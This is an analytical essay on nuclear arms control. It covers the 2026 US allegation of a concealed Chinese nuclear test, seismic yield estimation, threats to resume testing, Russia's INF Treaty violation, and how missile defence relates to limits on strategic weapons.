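Until 2026 the American claims about China were vaguer. In 2019 the State Department thought that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not call them violations. The 2020 report mentioned explosive containment chambers, extensive digging at the Lop Nur test site in north-western China, and interruptions in data from monitoring stations in China. The CTBTO disputed the claim about the data.

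On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He also said China had been preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations. Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said the event had occurred at 09:18 GMT with a magnitude of 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded it from about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

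The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time. After Yeaw's speech, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tons. He said these data alone could not establish the cause. Rusten places both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account.

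NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, detected a signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test but could not locate it precisely. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one station has a good recording. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said he could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found nothing conclusive either way in satellite images, according to IBTimes UK's *US Accuses China of Cheating on Nuclear Test Ban*.

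China called the allegation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. Just before accusing China, DiNanno had mentioned Trump's plan to resume testing, so the Americans did have a motive. The timing is also odd, because the State Department's April 2021 report covered 2020, and its public version criticized China for its secrecy and its apparent preparations to run Lop Nur all year, but not for a test in June. American analysts may have reached their conclusion later, or kept it secret to protect a source. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

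There are also reasons to take the charge seriously. China has dug at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur and expanded the housing there, and it is building up its arsenal quickly but has data from only 45 past tests. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks secret intelligence may support the accusation. The public evidence is consistent with a small explosion but falls well short of proving that one occurred, let alone that it was nuclear.

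### From a magnitude to a yield

Even if the tremor was a nuclear explosion, seismologists can infer little about the explosion's size from the magnitude alone. For tests in hard rock in geologically stable regions, they often use a formula published by the American seismologist John Murphy: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where m is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 2.75, log Y is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27, which gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tons.

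That figure assumes close contact with the rock. If the device was in a cavity, the true yield was larger by the decoupling factor. The choice of formula also matters. Under Nevada, where the Earth's upper layers absorb more of the energy, a constant of about 4.05 fits better than 4.45, and the same magnitude then implies more than three times the yield:

| Assumption | Constant 4.45 | Constant 4.05 |
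|---|---|---|
| Close contact with rock | 5 tons | 18 tons |
| Cavity in rock, factor of 20 | 110 tons | 370 tons |
| Cavity in rock, factor of 40 | 220 tons | 740 tons |
| Cavity in salt, factor of 70 | 380 tons | 1,300 tons |

Published estimates are closer to the right-hand column. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, calculated a yield of about 18 tons, or 400 to 700 tons if the explosion was fully decoupled. Dando suggested tens of tons, or hundreds of tons to a kiloton if the explosion took place in a large cavity. Lop Nur is probably more like the stable regions that Murphy's constant was meant for, but the formula comes from much larger explosions and may not hold for such small ones. The magnitude is also uncertain, and an error of 0.3 would change every figure in the table by a factor of 2.5.

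The salt figures are the least relevant, since China is known to have tested in granite and other rock. Without them the range is still 5 to 740 tons. The middle of that range matches DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" only if one assumes that China used a cavity, and the seismic record doesn't show whether it did.

Digging a cavity of the right size would be feasible. Eisenhower's advisers used a ratio of a million cubic metres for 10 kilotons. At that ratio, a 200-ton test would need about 20,000 cubic metres, a sphere some 34 metres across. Engineers have dug larger halls for underground power stations, although China would also have had to hide the excavated rock from satellites.

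The uncertainty about yield matters because China would have learned different things from a 5-ton test than from a 500-ton one. The National Academies judged in 2012 that hydronuclear experiments are useful mainly for safety tests and for checking some simple designs and computer codes. Explosions of up to 100 tons could also help a country develop low-yield weapons that don't use fusion fuel to boost their power. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could test compact weapons and pursue better implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides. Zhao suggests that China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war, or new warheads for hypersonic missiles.

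So a single test at the low end would have changed little, but a series at the high end could have given China some of the test data it lacks. The claim about preparations for larger tests is therefore the most worrying part of DiNanno's speech, and the United States has published even less evidence for it.

### How the threat to resume grew

In 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed an explosive nuclear test to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks. They did not carry one out, but the administration dropped the long-standing US policy of seeking to ratify the CTBT. When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, it promised not to test unless the United States did.

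Trump's order of 29 October 2025 followed Vladimir Putin's announcement that Russia had tested two new delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Neither test involved a nuclear explosion, so at first it was unclear what Trump meant by testing "on an equal basis". When CBS asked him about underground detonations in an interview, he replied that the United States would "test nuclear weapons like other countries do" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

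Putin told his officials to draw up options for resuming tests, though his spokesman said Russia would still wait for the United States to go first. China said it would keep to its moratorium. That autumn the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the CTBT, which passed by 168 votes to 1, with Russia and China in favour.

For decades each of these governments had in effect promised not to test as long as the others didn't. Such a promise is fairly stable while everyone believes the others are complying. Trump's version assumes that Russia and China are already testing, so the condition for an American test would already be met. Yeaw said in February that the United States would return to testing and follow the standard set by Russia and China, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). He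 ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere and gave no date. An "equal" American test could be anything from a hydronuclear experiment to an explosion of several hundred tons, depending on which accusation the president believed.

On 11 February David Beck, who runs the NNSA's weapons programmes, sent the laboratories a list of objectives for the end of 2028. Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that one was to "execute the President's directive" on testing, but that the memo listed the next steps as "TBD". An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity*, that decisions about testing belonged to the president. Two months later the agency published its largest budget request ever, with no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear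 testing line item* (2026). The NNSA needs two to three years to prepare a full test, so the end of 2028 would allow just enough time. A very small test in an existing tunnel could presumably come sooner.

America's allies did not endorse a return to testing. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in spring 2026, France backed the moratoria and called for voluntary measures to strengthen test verification. In *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, the UK government said it would maintain its own moratorium. The American delegation proposed multilateral talks on several subjects, including nuclear testing. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

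Members of both congressional armed services committees questioned officials about testing policy in April and May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in October that Trump would have to overcome substantial opposition from Congress and the public. Kimball campaigns against testing and cited no polls. But 72 per cent of Americans favoured continuing the moratorium in the 1993 poll, which suggests that such opposition would not be new.

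Kimball said in an earlier speech for the Arms Control Association that by September the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In mid-November Floyd warned that one country's test could set off a "domino effect", according to the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026).

The accusations also suggest that the ban still has some effect. DiNanno said that China hid its explosions because it knew they violated its commitments. If he is right, China still went to considerable trouble to appear to comply. Such secrecy limits how often a country can test and how large its tests can be. But the ban may not restrain rivals for long if they conclude that only they are obeying it.

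### Proposals to watch each other's test sites

Governments could address very small tests before the treaty enters into force. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups proposed that the nuclear powers open their test sites to confidence-building measures, but some states called the idea premature. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments.

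The method relies on neutrons, the particles that splitting atoms release and that keep a chain reaction going. A growing reaction releases far more of them than one that dies out, so a detector outside the steel chamber could show whether an experiment had produced a growing reaction. In principle, the detector would not have to reveal the design of the device inside. Rusten reports that the NNSA's laboratories have studied how to do this in their tunnels in Nevada.

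Observers would also be useful in Nevada, because the suspicion is mutual. In October 2023 the NNSA set off chemical explosives equal to 16.3 tons of TNT in a tunnel there, and instruments at least 250 kilometres away recorded the shock, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). The purpose was to improve detection of foreign tests, but Russia questioned it. The NNSA (2026) announced another chemical explosion in the same tunnel on 30 September, this time to study decoupling. A foreign seismologist could not have distinguished either blast from a small nuclear test by its seismic waves alone.

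Detectors would work only at experiments that the host had declared. They could not rule out a secret test in another tunnel or settle what happened in June 2020. They would help most with the Russian dispute, which is over what happens inside known facilities, and least with the kind of concealed explosion that DiNanno described.

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss the accusations and access to nuclear sites. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Jack Williams, 2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Washington had asked China to answer the accusations in confidential talks on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. In October CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. China raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*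 (2026).

The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) adds that they had also discussed test sites, but the talks were informal and Reuters could not confirm CNN's account. Guancha presents the visits as a way to build trust, separate from the three-way arms reductions that Trump wants and China rejects. China would give up less by accepting visits than by reducing its arsenal, but without radiation detectors, the Americans would learn little more from a tour than they already can from satellites.

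## The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Russia cheated on the treaty, and after five years of public accusations, the United States left it on 2 August 2019. By contrast, when the US government concluded that Russia was secretly carrying out very small nuclear tests, it complained but kept its own halt on testing.

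### What the treaty eliminated

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 km. It could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States, and some of those countries doubted that an American president would risk an attack on American cities to defend them. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in five European countries while offering talks on limiting such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Nearly three million people protested across Europe in October 1983. The first American missiles arrived late that year, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

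President Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up these missiles altogether. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987, and the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 with no end date. Within three years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a Russian test site, with an American inspection team present, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

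The treaty reduced each side's nuclear capability by less than these numbers suggest. It did not cover missiles fired from ships or aircraft, and each side could keep the warheads and guidance systems from the missiles it destroyed. Reagan's defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed, when a senator asked, that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead.

### Inspecting for zero

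The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also inspect the listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and keep a permanent team outside one missile factory in the other country. Inspectors had no right to go anywhere else. The inspections ended as scheduled in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. After that, each side relied on its own satellites and sensors.

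A limit of zero is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single banned missile is enough to show a violation, without counting the other side's total. The treaty also banned flight tests, which satellites and radar can detect from a distance.

But the two sides still had to agree on which missiles the ban covered, and this was hard for cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Because the missile can turn in flight or stop early, a foreign observer can measure how far it flew but has to estimate how far it could have flown.

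### The 9M729

The treaty allowed each side to conduct land-based tests of missiles designed for launch from ships or aircraft, as long as it fired them from a fixed launcher used only for testing. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia exploited this exception with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 km.

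Either set of tests could have been legal alone, the first for a ship-launched missile and the second for a short-range army missile. Together they gave Russia a missile that it could launch from a truck and knew could fly farther than the treaty allowed. The treaty covered this case because once a type of ground-launched missile counted as intermediate-range, every missile of that type did, however far it flew in a particular test.

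The United States took about ten years to explain all this in public:

| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 2008 | US intelligence notices suspicious Russian activity |
| Late 2011 | Officials begin to tell members of Congress |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department accuses Russia publicly, without naming the missile |
| March 2017 | A US general confirms that Russia has deployed the missile |
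| November 2017 | A White House official names it as the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Coats describes the two kinds of test |

The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) points out that the method of testing partly explains the delay. No single flight proved a violation, so American officials had to show that the same missile had flown from both launchers. They presumably did not want to reveal how they knew.

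Russia complained that it had received no details, but the State Department says it gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports a speech in which Christopher Ford of the National Security Council named the missile. Russia then changed its position, admitting that the 9M729 existed but denying that it could fly so far. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said the missile flew less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

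In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the treaty. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said Russia could scrap the 9M729 missile or its launcher, or verifiably shorten the missile's range (The Moscow Times, *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty*, 2018). At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile.

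Eight days later, Russia went ahead with a display without the exchange, showing the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. It said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 missile only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. No American or NATO officials came. Seeing the canister could not have settled the argument, because observers could not tell from it how much fuel the missile carries or how efficiently the engine burns it. Thompson said that even an inspection of the missile would not confirm its range.

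Russia very probably broke the treaty. The United States never published its flight data, so outsiders could not check the accusation, but two very different US administrations reached the same conclusion, and NATO's defence ministers called on Russia to return to compliance. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

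More inspections would probably not have prevented this. Russia began developing the missile in the mid-2000s, after the inspections had ended. Even if they had continued, inspectors could only have visited sites connected with the old missiles, and American intelligence noticed the tests anyway. The treaty's weakness was that it offered no way to settle a dispute. Either side could raise complaints in its Special Verification Commission, but the commission had no power to rule on them. It discussed the accusations in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving them.

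### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* lists three Russian accusations, which concerned missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland, target missiles, and armed drones.

The complaint about launchers had the most substance. The two Aegis Ashore bases hold their interceptors in the Mk-41 launcher, which on American warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. TASS reported that Ryabkov called this a direct breach of the treaty. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the land version lacked the software and fire-control hardware for Tomahawks and had never been tested with one, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*.

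The treaty's wording favoured the United States, because it classified launchers by the missiles each side had tested in them. Russia's worry was still reasonable, since satellites cannot detect whether software is missing. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land. The US Army's new Typhon launcher uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can also fire Tomahawks (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). This shows that the army could adapt the launcher for use on land, though it does not prove that the bases in Romania and Poland could have fired Tomahawks.

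The charge about target missiles was weak. The United States tests its interceptors against rockets with ranges similar to those of the banned missiles. The treaty did not ban rockets that neither side had designed or tested to carry weapons. Building targets may preserve some of the skills needed to build banned missiles, but doing so did not violate the treaty.

Armed drones exposed a gap in the treaty's definitions. The *INF Treaty Text* (1987) defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which also describes a drone. The United States argued that a drone is closer to an aircraft because it takes off from a runway, returns and lands. That is a sensible reading, since the negotiators did not have such drones in mind, but the distinction has become harder to maintain. Russia and Ukraine now launch one-way attack drones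 from the ground at targets far more than 500 km away, and these would clearly have met the definition.

The State Department said in December 2017 that Russia was using its accusations to deflect attention from its own missile, the 9M729, according to DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). This is plausible, since Russia long denied that the missile existed. But the United States could have let Russian experts examine the launchers in Romania without conceding anything about the 9M729, and its refusal in Geneva let Russia keep repeating its complaint.

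### China and the decision to withdraw

China never joined the treaty. It built a large force of land-based missiles that could strike Taiwan and American bases in Asia, most with ranges the treaty forbade to its members. Admiral Harry Harris, then the head of US Pacific Command, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that the treaty would have banned about 95 per cent of them had China joined. The United States could respond with missiles on ships and aircraft, but missiles on trucks are usually cheaper and easier to hide.

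Russia, which has a long border with China, had complained about the same problem. In October 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. China rejected the idea again in February 2019, when the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suggested it. China had little reason to accept, because it would have had to give up most of its missiles, while the United States had none of this kind left to give up.

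When President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, he said that Russia had violated the treaty, that China was outside it, and that both were expanding their intermediate-range forces. Yet ten months earlier his administration had ended a long review by deciding to stay in the treaty and put pressure on Russia. At the time, Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". The defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in early 2017 that Russia's violation would not give it a "significant military advantage".

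Russia's violation and China's missiles were already well known when Shannon spoke. The most obvious change after that was John Bolton's appointment as national security adviser in April 2018. In a 2011 newspaper article, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia, Bolton had argued that the treaty should gain more members or end, because countries such as China and Iran were free to build the missiles it banned. He made a similar case in Moscow in October 2018. On 3 August 2019, the day after the treaty ended, Trump's new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he would like to place ground-launched missiles in Asia, preferably within months.

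Bolton's hostility and the concern about China therefore explain the timing better than anything Russia did that year. But leaving would have been much harder without the Russian violation. It gave the United States its legal argument, since a party may suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously breached. It also led NATO governments, which wanted to keep the treaty, to blame mostly Moscow. American diplomats had been pressing Russia to give up the missile since 2013, without success. A president who valued arms control more might have accepted the exchange of displays and kept talking, but probably could not have stayed indefinitely in a treaty that restrained only one side. Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia quietly built its own missiles.

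The superpowers had tolerated each other's violations of the 1963 test ban, but those were leaks of radioactive gas that gave neither side a weapon the other had renounced. By late 2018, Russia had several battalions of 9M729s, a type of missile the United States had given up under the INF Treaty.

### What each side has deployed since

In 2019 Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles that the treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there, and he invited the United States to do the same. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin proposed inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the launchers in Romania and Poland. The United States said in early 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits and transparency,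 but it broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. It blamed American deployments, including the Typhon launcher, which the US Army had taken to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. The army had also sent the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile to Australia that month, the missile's first deployment abroad. These deployments were small, but they met Putin's condition for Asia.

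They do not explain Russia's plans in Europe, which were well advanced before the moratorium ended. In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, with inert projectiles instead of warheads. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) puts the missile's range at around 3,500 km and says it can carry up to six nuclear warheads. Three days before the moratorium ended, Putin announced that the missile was in serial production, and Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said that preparations to base it in Belarus would be finished in 2025.

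Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify the likely base, a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of a brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). Some claims about the deployment were still disputed at the end of November (Belarus Partisan, 2026, *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus*). Russia may also have formed a fifth battalion of 9M729s since 2019.

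The main American deployment planned for Europe did not take place. In 2024 the United States agreed to station Tomahawks in Germany from 2026, but Trump's May 2026 announcement that he would reduce US forces there was seen as cancelling the plan, according to Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany* reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz attributed the change to American stocks depleted by the wars in Iran and Ukraine.

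In July Merz announced that Germany would buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers. Hoffmann (2026) wrote in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement* that the German and US governments had still not completed the sale by early October, and expected the first missiles by 2030 if everything went well. German documents give 2031, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). The US Army plans to field three more Typhon batteries by 2028. YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026) reported that European countries are also developing their own long-range missiles, most of them due from 2027.

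## Missile defence and the limits on strategic arsenals, 1972 to 2026

Russia's complaint about the American launchers in Romania was part of an older argument over missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles and missile defences together. The United States left the treaty on defences in 2002. It and Russia still agreed on lower ceilings for offensive weapons afterwards, so it is disputed how much such ceilings ever depended on limiting defences.

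### How interceptors change an acceptable ceiling

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to strike back even after a surprise attack on its weapons. The number of warheads it owns therefore matters less than the number that would survive such an attack and get past the enemy's defences.

Suppose a country has 1,500 warheads and expects a first strike to destroy nine-tenths of them, leaving 150. Each enemy interceptor has an even chance of destroying one warhead, and the enemy spreads its interceptors evenly over the incoming warheads. The country's leaders want 100 warheads to get through. The last column gives the smallest arsenal that would achieve this if a first strike still destroyed nine-tenths of it:

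| Enemy interceptors | Warheads that get through, from an arsenal of 1,500 | Arsenal needed for 100 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 200 | 63 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 38 | 2,330 |
| 400 | 25 | 2,670 |

Each interceptor, up to 200, adds five warheads to the arsenal the country needs, because an interceptor stops half a warhead on average and only one in ten of the country's warheads survives. A ceiling of 1,500 warheads is just high enough against 100 interceptors, but against 200 the country would want 2,000 and would have a strong reason to refuse the ceiling.

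If the country launched all 1,500 warheads first, the same 100 interceptors would stop only about 50. A defence can therefore seem harmless to its owner because it could not stop a full attack, but still worry a rival thinking about retaliation.

The example overstates the problem for a country with many submarines, because those at sea would probably survive. If half of the 1,500 warheads survived, 700 would still get past 100 interceptors, and decoys would help more get through. But new missiles take many years to develop, so planners have to consider the defences they might face decades later.

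### The bargain of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT I interim agreement on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. It let each side protect two areas with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area. It also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors.

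SALT I could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, as the State Department (1972) told President Richard Nixon in a letter explaining both agreements. The United States also formally warned that it might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. No such limits took effect until 1994, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

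SALT I froze the number of fixed launchers for land-based long-range missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each side could add some launchers on submarines if it retired older ones. The agreement did not limit warheads, and it let the United States keep fitting its silos and submarines with missiles that carried several warheads each. The number of American warheads rose by thousands in the 1970s. The United States had developed these missiles partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and it kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty had largely removed that need. Limiting defences made a ceiling on offensive weapons easier to accept, but it did not stop the build-up of warheads.

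### SALT II, a ceiling without a treaty in force

SALT II, signed in June 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower limits on those carrying multiple warheads. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because President Jimmy Carter asked it to put the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Federation of American Scientists mistakenly writes that the Senate refused to ratify it.

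Ronald Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, but as president he promised in 1982 not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union also retired old missiles as it deployed new ones, though it never cut its total to 2,250. Washington accused it of testing a type of missile the treaty would have banned. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer follow the limits, and in November it exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

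Both sides had practical reasons to observe SALT II for so long. SALT II allowed most of the weapons they planned to build, and it limited the largest Soviet missiles to ten warheads each, though they could have carried more. The ABM Treaty was in force throughout, so neither side needed extra missiles to get past a large defence.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and START I

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, partly with weapons in space. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that research on the proposed defence stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and because of this dispute they left without an agreement to limit offensive weapons.

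Gorbachev later gave way and agreed to the INF Treaty without any limit on Reagan's programme. In 1989 his government also stopped requiring an agreement on defences before it would sign a strategic weapons treaty. By then the American programme had technical and financial problems, and the Soviet Union badly needed to spend less on arms.

The result was START I, signed in July 1991, which limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START I. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of December 2001. When the United States left the ABM Treaty six months later, Russia did not leave START I, which stayed in force until its term ended seven and a half years later.

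### START II and the end of the ABM Treaty

START II, which the two presidents signed in January 1993, fared worse. It would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but Russia ratified it only in 2000 and attached conditions, according to *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002). The United States had to approve a package of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty, and Russia could leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

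President Clinton tried to persuade Russia to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a national missile defence, but Russia refused. George W. Bush considered the treaty out of date and gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Bush said in his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002) that the task was now to build defences against "limited missile attacks". Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

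Boese calls the Russian announcement "more symbolic than substantive", although its timing suggests that the American withdrawal killed START II. The United States had never met Russia's conditions, so the treaty already had little chance of taking effect. Russia also had its own reasons to dislike it. Russia had a larger share of its warheads than the United States did on land-based missiles that carried several warheads each, and it would have had to replace these with many expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported at the time that Russian military experts found the restrictions onerous. Many Russian politicians came to support START II only because they hoped to use it to save the ABM Treaty.

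Russia had claimed that the whole framework of offensive arms control depended on the ABM Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). The framework survived in a looser form. In May 2002 Bush and Vladimir Putin had already signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which required each side to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. SORT did not limit missiles or launchers and had no inspections of its own. It allowed multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and either side could leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

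### European interceptors and Russia's new weapons

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against Iran. Russia objected strongly, although ten interceptors would add only 50 warheads to the arsenal needed in the example above. President Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009 in favour of smaller interceptors on ships and later at bases in Romania and Poland. In 2013 he cancelled a planned, more advanced interceptor that might have been able to hit long-range missiles. Russia continued to object, arguing that the United States could improve the interceptors or add more.

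The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, during this dispute, when no treaty limited missile defence. In the preamble, they recognised the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia added a statement that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its strategic forces. The United States then had about 30 interceptors in Alaska and California that could hit long-range missiles, and it has 44 today. In the example, 44 interceptors would raise the arsenal needed from 1,000 warheads to 1,220, still well below New START's limit of 1,550.

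On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new weapons as an answer to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The Sarmat, a heavy missile, could reach the United States over the South Pole, while the main American radars face north. The Avangard, a gliding warhead, would manoeuvre inside the atmosphere, below the height at which the interceptors in Alaska and California work. Putin also described a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both of which Russia tested in October 2025. The torpedo would avoid missile defences altogether by travelling under water. Neither the cruise missile nor the torpedo fitted New START's definitions, so Russia was responding to missile defences partly with weapons that the treaty did not count.

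### Were the defences a pretext?

Critics of the Russian position say, with good evidence, that American defences were always too weak to matter and gave Moscow an excuse for what it wanted to do anyway. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, put American spending on missile defence at more than $500 billion over about seventy years. They write that no system has shown it could stop even one missile or warhead in the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Russia kept START I after the ABM Treaty ended, gave up only a treaty it disliked, and later accepted lower limits. Soviet engineers had also begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, long before the American withdrawal that Putin blamed for the Avangard.

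But Russia's muted reaction in 2002 does not show that it was indifferent to defences. The Arms Control Association suggested at the time that Moscow may have stayed calm partly because it thought a national defence was unlikely soon. Gorbachev also does not seem to have been looking for an excuse at Reykjavik, since he wanted deep cuts and gave them up for the time being over a defence that did not yet exist. And Russia would have had little reason to develop a warhead that flies under interceptors, or a missile that avoids radars, without some worry about future defences. Small defences were probably a real but minor concern for Russia, and a convenient argument when it had other reasons to object. That would explain why New START was possible without the ABM Treaty, but it gives little reason to think that limits would survive a much larger defence.

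### Golden Dome

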